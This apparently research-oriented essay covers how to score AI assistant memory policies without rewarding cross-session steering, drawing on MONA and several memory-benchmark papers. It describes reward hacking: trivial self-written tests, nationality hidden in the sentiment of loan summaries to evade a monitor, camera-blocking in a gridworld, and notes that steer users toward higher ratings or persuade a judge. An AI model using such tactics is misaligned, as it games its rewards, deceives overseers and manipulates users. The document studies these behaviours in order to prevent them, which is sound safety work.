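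Held-out simulated users should differ from the training users in how they respond to influence. In MultiSessionCollab, the training and evaluation profiles have different personas and preferences, but Llama-3.3-70B plays them all. If that model gives in whenever an assistant sounds certain, a lawyer in the training set and a nurse in the evaluation set will both do so. A tactic that exploits this weakness would pass the test, even though it may work only on that model and fail on most people.

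In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, all dealing with the same agent. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models specially trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

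The simulators were too cooperative and too similar. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also overrated the agent. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

These errors could distort a search over memory policies in more than one direction. If a user states every preference at the start, memory has little to add, so Facts would look less useful than it is. If ratings are already inflated, flattery cannot raise them as much, which would hide some of Steer's advantage. But a user who never objects would not penalize Steer for behavior that would annoy a real customer. A population with little variety may include none of the few people a targeting policy would exploit.

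An obvious precaution is to simulate the held-out users with a different model from the one used in the search. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated users across 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and took a first step towards closing it by pairing simulators with complementary behaviour. Mixing simulators should make it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting one model's quirks, but it can't reproduce human weaknesses that none of the models has.

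All these comparisons concern behaviour within a single conversation or task, but a memory policy works across several. The closest to a multi-session comparison is Mehri and colleagues' study of 19 people, whose results broadly agreed with their simulations. By the third session, the median conversation with memory took 6 turns in the coding group and 4 in the mixed-task group, compared with 10 and 8 without memory. The study supports using simulated users to test whether memory saves effort, but it provides much less evidence about steering, because participants adopted their preferences for the study and each spent only about an hour and a half on it.

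## Judging memory entries by approval instead of by outcome

A test on new users still relies on star ratings, so a memory entry that leads all users to give higher ratings will pass it. An alternative is an *approval score*, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful an entry is likely to be and whether an assistant should store it at all. The overseer can be a person or a language model and reads the entry without seeing how the assistant used it in later sessions.

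### Scoring the session and the notes

The procedure is the same as in fixed-memory scoring, with one extra step. Before the software deletes what the candidate wrote, the overseer reads the session's transcript and judges the new entries. Over *K* cases, the candidate's score is

V(p) = (1/K) Σ_k [ r(p, m_k, u_k) + v(e_k, τ_k, m_k) ],

where r is the session's result, m_k and u_k are the starting store and user, τ_k is the transcript, e_k is the set of entries the candidate wrote, and v is the overseer's approval of them.

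With v added, Facts can earn credit for its notes and no longer has to tie with None. Changing the user still earns nothing.

The overseer should give the session's entries a single score as a set. If it scored each entry separately and added the scores, a policy could raise its total by splitting one fact into five entries.

Deleting the entries afterwards still matters, because a candidate that kept its notes for the next scored session would gain from its earlier steering.

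Twenty candidates with 100 sessions each and five entries per session would produce 10,000 entries to read, so a language model would have to judge most of them while people check a sample.

### The objective

The design adapts Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues introduced in January 2025. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Steer's rating note fits this definition because writing it earns no reward in session 1, and the assistant in session 2 can follow the note only if it was written.

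In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

r(s_i, π(s_i)) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, π(s_j)) ],

where γ discounts later rewards. The sum is what makes it worthwhile to set something up now and profit later. MONA replaces the sum with a forecast, so the policy maximises

r^I(s_i, π(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, π(s_i)).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but r^A must not depend on the action's observed results. The agent can therefore still learn to plan, as long as the overseer can see why the plan is good.

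Farquhar and colleagues use the path test described earlier for causal influence diagrams to prove what a learner has an incentive to control when it takes an action. An ordinary learner has an incentive to control the current state and reward and every later one, while a MONA learner has an incentive to control only the current state, r^I and r^A. They differ because, in ordinary learning, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward, which counts towards the agent's utility. Under MONA, neither those later rewards nor anything downstream of them counts, so no path through a later state reaches the utility.

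Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control r^A, so it may gain by misleading the overseer. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour, because an agent could stumble on a multi-step hack by accident or bring one from earlier training.

Two further results show how well MONA can do in principle. If r^A equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If r^A comes from an expert's policy instead, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But both results define reward as the environment's own reward signal, which could be star ratings. In that case, an overseer who could predict ratings perfectly would approve of Steer's note, because the note does raise them. The overseer of a memory policy therefore has to forecast the benefit to the user, not the rating.

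### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let a reward for a later step reinforce an earlier one.

Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt described it as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

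After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA learner called Python's sorting function. Across ten random seeds per method, ordinary learning got more of the measured reward than MONA but did worse on unseen tests.

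Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while income minus expenses matched it 70% of the time. Without using nationality, the model could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

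The ordinary learner beat that limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, one summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary learner's performance but did not affect the MONA learner, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality. These results come from five seeds.

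The monitor missed the coded summaries, and it would have missed them under MONA too. But the MONA learner didn't write any, because a slanted summary earned no reward when it was written. Likewise, a memory overseer doesn't have to recognise every note that steers future sessions, so long as it gives no credit for the steering.

In the camera gridworld, an agent on a four-by-four grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. It can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box. Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best action in each position over a chosen number of future steps. For approval, they used the expected future reward of a policy that does the task as intended.

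With this approval, the agent pushed in a single box when it looked one step ahead, but blocked the camera when it looked further. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The result also held for a neural network trained by policy gradients, averaged over ten trials. When training started from a network that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior.

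*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Heath (2026), builds on this setting. Using result files the original team had released, Heath confirmed a hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary learning and 0.0% for MONA. He then replaced the exact approval with approval learned from sampled runs. One model predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another predicted the chance of hacking, and the agent's reward was the first prediction minus the second.

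In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes the low score to too little training: the agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

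### When approval came from a frozen model

The most important result for memory comes from a version of MONA that failed. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model, one whose weights training did not change, read the summary and make the loan decision. They then used the reward from that decision as the summary's approval, in place of the rater's. The learner still optimised one step at a time and got no credit for its own later decisions.

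Reward hacking returned. The learner encoded nationality in the sentiment of its summaries, and the frozen model rejected applicants whose summaries were negative. Swapping nationalities again changed the decisions. Freezing the second model had stopped the learner from coordinating with its future self, but the learner could still find out what influenced the frozen model's decisions.

A related analysis suggests that slanted summaries can work with little coordination between writer and reader. The researchers gave a frozen model the summaries written by the ordinary learner and compared its decisions with the learner's own. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the learner, so the slanted summaries were already influencing a model that had not been trained to use them. Later the learner did better, apparently because it had learned to interpret its own signals better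 than another model could. Memory swapping would remove this later gain, which depends on a shared code, but not the earlier effect, which works on any reader of English.

The same mistake is easy to make with memory. A developer who wants an objective measure of an entry's worth might give the entry to a fixed assistant, simulate the next session with and without it, and credit the writer with the difference in ratings. This is still outcome scoring, although it looks like approval because it involves none of the candidate's own later sessions. Facts's notes add 0.10 to any assistant's rating and Steer's add 0.16, so Facts would score 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and Steer 0.58 + 0.16 = 0.74. These are the same scores they got when each candidate wrote its own store and then served a new user.

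How much damage this does depends on the outcome. If the frozen assistant answered questions about train times, Steer's advice about ratings would be useless to it. But marking answers right or wrong is not complete protection, because the loan decisions also had right answers, and using nationality was the best way to get them right.

Outcomes can also affect approval through the overseer's training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a judging model on last year's logs to predict which entries led to good sessions, as measured by star ratings. The model will learn that notes about when to ask for a rating predict five stars, and will approve them without access to any later session.

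Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column applies each one to a memory entry.

| Source of approval | For a memory entry |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Would the reviewer want this note if they had to plan the next trip? |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Would this note help the assistant plan it? |
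| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A prediction market or a specialised model forecasts the effect |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The reviewer plans a simulated trip with the note, and the result becomes the approval |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The assistant does the same |
| The real outcome | The user rates the next real session |

They expect that predicting an action's usefulness to the agent will often be the right choice, and they used this approach in their main experiments. Having a stronger predictor make the forecast creates its own problem, because traders in a market on loan decisions might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why. A market on next month's star ratings would similarly, and correctly, price Steer's notes above Facts's.

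### What existing scores look at

Several recent systems already score memory work before a long run of sessions is over. They differ in what the score depends on.

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write memories. Before training, a stronger model writes questions and answers about each session, some of which connect it to earlier memories. During training, the small model writes several versions of the memory for each session. A capable fixed model answers the questions from each version, and a judge marks the answers. The reward is the share marked correct, reduced when the memory is much longer or shorter than an expert's. The small model was trained only on LongMemEval and reached 84.23% on LoCoMo, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet answering the test questions.

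This reward doesn't depend on later sessions, but it does depend on a frozen reader. The questions reduce the risk this creates, because they were written before the candidate's memory existed and are about what the user said. Steer's rating notes would help answer none of them and might slightly lower its score by adding length. But the reward can't penalize an entry for being improper. If one of the questions is about the user's divorce, a policy scores higher by storing the divorce.

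*All-in-One Memory*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), comes closer to judging by approval alone. Given a question, an agent searches a history, adds notes to a working memory or skips what it found, and decides when to stop. A separate reward model scores every step. Its training began with rules that compare the sources of each note with *gold evidence*, the passages known to support the right answer, and then taught it to prefer a reasoning model's step-by-step scores over the rule-based ones. A frozen model writes the final answer from the notes, but the reward does not depend on whether that answer is correct.

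So neither a later outcome nor a frozen reader affects the score. This scoring is hard to apply to persistent memory, because if the assistant writes an entry in March and the question arrives in June, there is no gold evidence for the question when the entry is written. A developer could wait until June and work backwards from the questions users asked, but with live users the entry may have influenced those questions.

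In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with memories about them and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions on using memory, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it had instructions to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

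The researchers then fitted a model to these choices, using twelve features of the answers and memories. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among participants left out of the fitting, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 judging directly. Participants who repeated their clear judgments three days later picked the same side 73.9% of the time, so the model's accuracy is close to the highest that can be expected. Nobody has yet used the model to train an assistant.

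These users judged replies, so anyone scoring an entry this way would first have to run a reader with that entry to get a reply, which is a later outcome. The users' preferences also reflected form, with the number of headings and the length of the answer having the most influence. A memory policy could exploit both by storing "likes detailed answers with plenty of headings" for everyone.

*Learning to Remember*, by Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), contrasts with approval-based scoring because it explicitly rewards outcomes. A single model builds a memory from a stream of text and then answers several questions from it. The reward for each memory-writing session is the average result on those later questions, plus a smaller reward for valid tool use. The same model writes and reads the memory and is trained on both tasks, so nothing in the setup would discourage it from writing in a private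 code.

| Score | What it looks at | Later outcomes | Frozen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemBuilder | Answers to prepared questions on the latest session | No | Yes |
| All-in-One Memory | Notes and search steps for a known question | No | No |
| Memory-Aware Reward Modeling | Users' choices between replies | Yes, a single reply | Yes |
| Learning to Remember | Average result on later questions | Yes | No, the reader is in training |
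| Approval score | The transcript and the new entries | No | No |

The note-writing reward that Mehri and colleagues used for MultiSessionCollab belongs with the approval score in this table, since a judge read each note.

### A rubric for entries

An overseer needs something more definite to go on than "useful and proper". Four questions cover most of the cases so far:

1. Does the transcript support the entry?
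2. Does it bear on something the user has said they want?
3. Is it free of instructions to the later assistant or to whoever grades the session?
4. Could the user understand it and correct it?

The entry "Prefers trains; fewer transfers" passes easily. The user stated this preference, it concerns travel, and the entry describes it without giving instructions. The user could also qualify it, for example by replying that a transfer is fine if it saves an hour. The entry "Open with that, and ask for the rating before discussing prices" fails because it gives instructions. It is also unlikely to reflect a stated preference, since few users say they want to be guided toward higher ratings.

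Asking whether the transcript supports an entry would catch overgeneralised notes like the one GPT-6 Luna wrote in Cahyono's experiments. Asking whether an entry serves the stated aims would usually keep a mention of a lucky red armband out of a travel assistant's memory. Williams and colleagues found that a model could use that detail to decide whom to manipulate, but an overseer unaware of their experiment would have no reason to remove it other than its irrelevance to those aims.

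The rule against instructions needs an exception for standing requests from users. "Reply in Spanish" is an instruction, but it is also a good memory. The policy can keep it by recording who gave it, as in "Asked on 3 March for replies in Spanish." The entry about hotels could become "Said on 3 March that a list of eight hotels was overwhelming." The later assistant can then interpret that fact, and may show all eight hotels on a trip where price matters more.

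Users can correct an entry most easily if the assistant shows them what it has stored. The rubric covers only whether the user *could* correct the entry. Basing approval on whether they did would require watching what happened next.

An honest entry can pass all four tests and still do harm, as "Prefers short, simple answers" did in Cahyono's tests. The harm there came largely from how the assistant used the entry. The developer would do better to fix that than to reject the entry, which would mean ignoring what the user asked for.

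### The margin in the running example

Suppose the overseer values accurate facts about the user at 0.08, below the 0.10 they are worth. The None policy then scores 0.60, and the Facts policy scores 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68. The Steer policy scores 0.58 + 0.08 + x, where x is the value the overseer gives to Steer's steering entries, so Steer wins only if x is above 0.02.

As under fixed-memory scoring, that margin comes from Steer's closing remarks. Without them, Steer would win with any positive x. An overseer who only ignores steering entries leaves no margin for error, so rejected entries should lower a policy's score.

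How large a penalty is needed depends on how often the overseer notices. Suppose it recognises steering entries with probability q and subtracts c for them. When it misses them, it takes them for useful notes and adds 0.06. On average,

x = 0.06(1 − q) − cq.

An overseer that imposes no penalty has to catch more than two thirds of steering entries to keep x below 0.02, while one that imposes a penalty of c = 0.06 only has to catch a third. For the version of Steer without closing remarks, the overseer would have to catch every steering entry if it imposed no penalty, and just over half with c = 0.06.

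The penalty has to reflect the rubric, though. An overseer who penalizes anything slightly unusual will lower both x and the 0.08 for useful facts.

### Entries that persuade the judge

That calculation optimistically holds q fixed during the search. The search keeps whatever the overseer approves, including entries that are good only at getting approval. This is the incentive to control r^A that remains in the theorem.

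A policy is more likely to drift towards whatever the judging model overrates than to try something as crude as ending an entry with "verified by the user; essential for future sessions." *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports evidence of such preferences. A GPT-5.2 judge that saw each pair of answers in both orders chose the one with memory in 67.2% of cases, and a ready-made reward model did so in 81.1%, while the users themselves did so in 45.0%. Both models judged replies, not memory entries, but a judge of entries with the same preference would probably overvalue personal detail, and the search would then favour policies that store more of it.

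Farquhar and colleagues reply that a hack confined to one step is usually easier to detect and prevent than one spread over several. They call this argument pragmatic, and it seems fair for memory, because everything that persuades the overseer has to be in the few lines it reads, and a person can read the same lines. A policy can exploit a multi-session score with any note that raises it, even one that looks innocent.

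Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides can make single-step hacking more likely, so the overseer should see the entry and the transcript but not the candidate's reasons for storing the entry. The proposing model should not read the judge's comments on individual entries, even though in searches like MAPE it reads almost everything else. Withholding these comments would slow the search, since they are also the best guide to writing better notes.

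The developer can also check whether the winning policy fools the model judge. After the search, people could grade 200 entries from the winning policy and 200 from a hand-written one, without knowing which policy wrote which. If the judge scores the winning policy's entries higher by a much wider margin than the people do, the search has probably found a policy that fools the judge.

Judging memory entries by approval does not stop a candidate from gaming the current session's result. A candidate that flatters the user and gets five stars in the same session has hacked the reward in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve sycophancy.

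### Harm spread over many entries

Suppose a policy records that the user "liked the Grand's breakfast", "found the Grand quiet" and "thought the Grand was good value", but never records praise for other hotels. The user did say all three things, and each entry passes the rubric. But after a year the store contains only praise for one chain, and the assistant recommends nothing else.

Approval scoring partly addresses this problem because it never rewards the pattern. The policy gets the same score for the three notes about the Grand as for three equally accurate notes about different hotels. The bias could still arise by accident, for instance if the writing model detects praise more readily than complaints. Removing the incentive doesn't prevent such accidents, as the recommender experiment with path-specific objectives showed.

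The overseer can catch some of them by judging a larger unit. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. For memory, this might mean comparing the whole store before and after a session and asking what a stranger would now believe about the user. A stranger who read the store above would think that the user had only ever stayed at the Grand. But a store with 300 entries is hard to judge, and an overseer who skims it may miss a bad line that they would have caught if they had read it alone.

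A developer could also score a few real sessions and apply approval only at the end. Farquhar and colleagues describe this compromise, in which the agent optimises actual rewards over several steps and the overseer's forecast covers the rest. In the gridworld, longer horizons improved performance but made hacking more common. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. Steer needs only two sessions, one to write a note and the next to be rewarded for its effect, so even a two-session horizon is too long.

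### Useful entries the judge does not understand

An overseer can also reject good entries. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until the game was over. MONA would have had trouble learning such a move because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

Few facts about a person's travel habits are that deep, and a user can't correct an entry that nobody understands. Overseers are more likely to reject useful entries that serve a technical purpose. In *All-in-One Memory*, for example, Wang and colleagues store each event in four forms: the original text, a summary, a short label, and questions that the event could answer. The questions help the search step match a later request. An overseer who found "Which hotels near Kyoto station have a late check-in?" in a memory store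 might reject it because the user never asked that.

The developer can avoid this by having the overseer judge the content before any code reformats it, provided the code cannot add its own content. That is harder in a search like ALMA, which varies the code that builds the store. The overseer would have to read a graph of linked records or rely on a plain-language description that the candidate itself produced.

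Allowing the policy to justify an odd entry would save some good entries from rejection, but it would also give the policy more opportunity to persuade the overseer. A safer compromise is to let it attach evidence but no argument. For the note about museums that close on Mondays, the policy could quote the message in which the user reported finding the doors locked. An overseer who had thought the note too trivial to keep could then see that the closure had already wasted the user's morning.

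## What the designs cost in capability and how much steering pressure they leave

When Steer's tactics work on users in general, approval scoring is the only design so far that ranks Facts first, and only if the overseer gives Steer's rating notes less than 0.02 of credit. The others either still select Steer or give Facts no advantage over a policy that remembers nothing.

### The designs compared

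The table shows the results of the running example. "Worth to the user" is a policy's average over two sessions, excluding any gain from steering. It is 0.60 for None, 0.65 for Facts and 0.64 for Steer. A route is open if a candidate can use it to benefit from its actions in an earlier session. Steering within one session remains possible under every design.

| Design | Policy selected | Worth to the user | Routes still open | Useful writing |
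|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-session score | Steer | 0.64 | Later assistant, user, grader | Rewarded |
| Candidate's own store, new user (as in ALMA) | Steer | 0.64 | Later assistant, grader | Rewarded |
| Fixed-memory scoring | None and Facts tie | 0.60 or 0.65 | All closed | Ignored |
| Store and user swapped, 3 candidates | None | 0.60 | All closed | Penalised |
| Store and user swapped, large population | None and Facts tie | 0.60 or 0.65 | Closed except between related candidates | Almost ignored |
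| Only the store swapped, large population | Steer | 0.64 | User | Almost ignored |
| User-level split | Steer, or Facts if the tactic fails on new users | 0.64 or 0.65 | Later assistant, user, grader | Rewarded |
| Cross-user reading | Steer, or a tie between None and Facts if the tactic fails on other people | 0.64, or 0.60 to 0.65 | Later assistant, grader | Rewarded for general lessons, ignored for personal facts |
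| Approval score | Facts, if the overseer gives steering notes little credit | 0.65 | All closed, but a candidate can mislead the overseer | Rewarded if the overseer sees its value |

On these figures, users are better off with Steer than with None, because Steer stores the same accurate facts as Facts does. So if a developer using fixed-memory scoring breaks the tie in favour of None, they avoid Steer but leave users with a worse assistant.

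But the figures assume that steering has no effect on the user, when it may do harm. A traveller who hears the price last may pay more for the same room. Steer is worse than None only if such harm exceeds 0.04 per session on average. Over ten sessions the threshold rises to almost 0.09, because accurate facts help in every session after the first.

The cost of leaving writing unrewarded therefore depends on how much good writing adds. The published searches give some idea of this.

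### What searched memory adds

Ding and colleagues report each memory system's accuracy and running cost. The cost includes calls to language models and to the model that measures similarity in meaning, both while building the store and while answering, but excludes storage and the search itself. The LoCoMo figures are for GPT-4.1 mini, and the LongMemEval figures are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

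| System | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo cost per 1,000 questions | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 80.87% | $12.54 | 59.75% | $22.27 |
| Plain retrieval of ten messages | 51.19% | $0.25 | 66.00% | $2.62 |
| Mem0 | 75.98% | $1.10 | 47.25% | $93.55 |
| A-Mem | 67.25% | $8.60 | 58.00% | $661.97 |
| LightMem | 61.74% | $0.56 | 59.50% | $26.59 |
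| SimpleMem | 80.80% | $5.46 | 50.25% | $144.74 |
| Zep | 58.00% | $11.76 | 47.25% | $2,367.28 |
| MAPE, accuracy only | 87.94% | $7.21 | 77.00% | $52.84 |
| MAPE, accuracy and cost | 85.18% | $2.03 | 72.25% | $5.76 |

When the search also counted cost, the selected program was 2.76 points less accurate and 72% cheaper on LoCoMo, and 4.75 points less accurate and 89% cheaper on LongMemEval.

On LongMemEval, nearly all of that saving came from writing to memory. The accuracy-only program has a language model extract short notes from every session, which accounts for about 92% of its cost. The cost-aware program stores the conversations as they are, finds passages by keyword, and makes no model calls until a question arrives. On LoCoMo, the cost-aware program also retrieves raw conversation, and it consults extracted facts only for questions that require counting or adding things up across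 sessions.

LongMemEval makes writing to memory look unusually compute-intensive because each history serves a single question. In MAPE's LoCoMo evaluation, each conversation serves about 163 questions on average, so the compute used for writing is spread across them. The cost-aware program made 40% fewer model calls than the accuracy-only one on LoCoMo, compared with 90% fewer on LongMemEval. A consumer assistant that reads the same store for years is more like LoCoMo in this respect.

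The accuracy-only program's lead also depends on the answering model. With Qwen on LoCoMo, the cost-aware program came first, at 81.33% against 78.58% for the accuracy-only program. The accuracy-only program leaves the last step of working out a date to the answering model, and Qwen often gave the date of the conversation instead of the date of the event.

Ding and colleagues then took the accuracy-only program found by the LongMemEval search and removed parts of it. When the program no longer showed the answering model the raw conversation, accuracy fell from 77.00% to 70.50% on LongMemEval and from 75.90% to 63.73% on LoCoMo. Removing the part that sorts questions by type and prepares the evidence for each, for example by calculating dates or counting items in code, lowered accuracy to 70.75% on LongMemEval and 71.46% on LoCoMo. Removing both parts lowered it to 63.00% and 63.12%. With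 only the extracted notes left, the program did worse on LongMemEval than plain retrieval.

These tests show that raw text and careful reading both matter. They don't isolate the value of the notes, which would require testing a version with raw text and careful reading but no notes.

For ALMA, Xiong and colleagues repeated their comparison using a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. Average success was 41.1% without memory, 48.6% with the best hand-built design and 53.9% with the designs found by search. A hand-built design still beat the searched one, 38.0% to 33.3%, on one of the four benchmarks, a puzzle game in which players change the rules. The best hand-built design overall was the simplest. It saves records of past attempts and retrieves the one whose task is most similar to the current task.

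### How much of the skill lies in reading

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on elaborate memory writing. It compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval from the raw history, on three benchmarks and with three language models. The memory system beat two rounds of plain retrieval in only nine of the 99 comparisons, and never on LongMemEval.

He and colleagues call the questions that a memory system gets right and retrieval gets wrong its *memory benefit*, and the reverse its *memory tax*. Most of the systems had both. To find the source of the tax, they gave the answering model only the entries that held the evidence for each question. Accuracy rose, so part of the problem was finding the right entries. When writing to memory, the systems had split the evidence across several entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that it no longer resembled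 the question. In other cases they had lost the information altogether.

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a stronger version of plain retrieval. It cuts the history into overlapping windows of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest to the question, and uses a second model to pick the best 15. It ranked first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model. On one benchmark, where it scored 48.32%, adding either summaries or a graph of connections lowered the score by nearly 6 points, and searching extracted facts instead of raw text lowered it by almost 20.

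How a system searches raw text matters a great deal. With GPT-4.1 mini on LoCoMo, this version scored 93.70% and the plain retrieval in MAPE's comparison scored 51.19%, though neither wrote any notes. The gap is only a rough guide because the two papers used different sets of questions and graded answers differently. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that searches unmodified chat logs by keyword, as many times as needed. It averaged 58.2% over six benchmarks, against 53.2% for the best structured memory.

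We can infer from these results that fixed-memory scoring loses less capability when the assistant keeps raw transcripts and its performance depends mostly on how well it reads them. If every candidate saves the full transcript, the candidates don't differ in what they write, so the search misses nothing by not scoring it. A policy like None can't tie with Facts, because no candidate can store nothing. The prepared stores will also resemble those in deployment, since both contain ordinary conversations, and every candidate can load the same store.

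A transcript can still steer later sessions because it contains the assistant's own words. A remark such as "you always do well when you trust my first pick" may come up again months later. Fixed-memory scoring doesn't reward such remarks, but it doesn't prevent them.

### Where raw transcripts are not enough

The inference is weakest for agents that learn from long tasks. In ALMA's tests with GPT-5-mini, retrieving the raw record of a similar attempt gained 7.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the searched designs. The searched designs wrote more. They stored details such as room layouts for household chores and text adventures, and built libraries of strategies for the harder games.

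The difference was larger on websites. Sui and colleagues tested agents on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, using a Qwen model that can read images. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 22.31% of tasks. Retrieving raw records of past attempts lowered this to 15.40%, while the searched memory program raised it to 45.25%. On WebVoyager, another web benchmark, raw records raised success from 36.32% to 43.90%, and the searched program raised it to 51.84%. The searched programs could also retrieve screenshots and had better ways of choosing what to show, so writing doesn't explain the whole difference.

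These agents have fewer opportunities for steering because there is usually no user to influence between tasks, and success depends mostly on what the agent did. A developer could score each candidate on a store that the candidate wrote, as ALMA does, and check mainly for exploits of the environment or the grader.

The benchmarks may also understate the value of writing notes for conversations. He et al. found that very simple keyword matching scored above 50% on some popular memory benchmarks, which leaves little room for good notes to raise the score. On MINT-Eval, which has more questions that require combining information from many places, two memory systems beat plain retrieval by 3.3 and 3.9 points with GPT-5.6 Luna.

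Text takes up little storage. A LongMemEval history of 115,000 tokens is roughly half a megabyte. But agents that save screenshots fill space much faster, and a device that keeps its memory locally may have to choose what to discard. That choice is part of writing to memory, and scoring from a fixed store gives no information about how to make it.

Privacy is a stronger reason not to keep everything. A full transcript can include a user's divorce, a diagnosis or a remark about a colleague, none of which a travel assistant needs. A user may prefer an assistant that keeps twenty short entries they can read and correct. What the assistant can use from past sessions then depends on how well those entries are written, so a search that ignores writing would miss most of the problem.

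### A combined protocol

A developer can search for policies for reading memory and policies for writing it separately, and score each in the way that suits it. The following procedure combines the designs described so far, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

1. **Prepare the users and stores.** Divide the users into one group for the search and another for a final test. Have a policy from outside the search build the stores, with some short histories and some long ones. Keep raw transcripts where privacy and space allow, and check the stores for notes that steer.
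2. **Search for better reading.** Vary how candidates retrieve and prepare evidence. Use fixed-memory scoring with the prepared stores. Where possible, grade answers against known facts instead of using star ratings.
3. **Freeze the reader and search for better writing.** Give each candidate the same session transcripts and let it write entries. Score the entries by approval, using the rubric.
4. **Limit what the proposing model reads.** It can see code, error messages, the sessions used to score reading, and a candidate's overall approval score. Withhold logs and ratings from any session that read the candidate's own notes, and the overseer's comments on individual entries.
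5. **Choose the winner.** Use only the scores from the two searches.
6. **Run the multi-session test as a report.** Let the winner serve the second group of users over many sessions. Publish the result and have people read a sample of the entries, but don't use the scores to rank candidates.

Step 4 stops the proposing model from picking up steering tactics in the logs of later sessions. This restriction limits capability less in the search for policies for reading memory, because the proposing model can still trace each wrong answer to the step that caused it, as MAPE's diagnosis agent does.

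The search for a writing policy loses more information, because the proposing model won't learn that a note confused the later assistant or was never retrieved. The developer can recover some of this with recorded conversations and questions prepared in advance, as MemBuilder does. That brings back a frozen reader and the weakness that the loan experiment exposed, so the questions should cover only what the user said.

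Separating the searches also gives up any benefit from designing reading and writing together. It might help for the writer to label entries in a way that a particular reader can use, but this protocol fixes the reader first. The developer could repeat steps 2 and 3 with stores from the new writer, but then notes that influenced the overseer in one round would shape the next reader, much as an inherited store did under fixed-memory scoring.

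### Choosing the winner by the multi-session test

After step 4, several finalists will probably have similar scores. Running them all through the multi-session test and keeping the best could reward influence over users. Ding and colleagues choose their final programs in a comparable way, but they use recorded conversations, so their selection can't reward such influence. For the accuracy-only search, they shortlist the top fifth of candidates by search accuracy, plus the one with the most direct descendants, and test the shortlist on the evaluation questions. They exclude programs that would be impractical at scale and report the most accurate of the rest. Selecting on the evaluation questions may make the reported accuracy slightly too high.

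Using a multi-session test with live users to choose among the finalists would restore some of the steering pressure that the earlier steps removed. Suppose the search put no pressure towards steering, but 5% of its finalists steer by accident. These score 0.69 on the test and the others score 0.65. A developer who picks a finalist at random gets a steering policy 5% of the time. If the test is precise and the developer picks the highest score, they get a steering policy whenever the shortlist contains one.

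| Finalists in the multi-session test | Chance that the winner steers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

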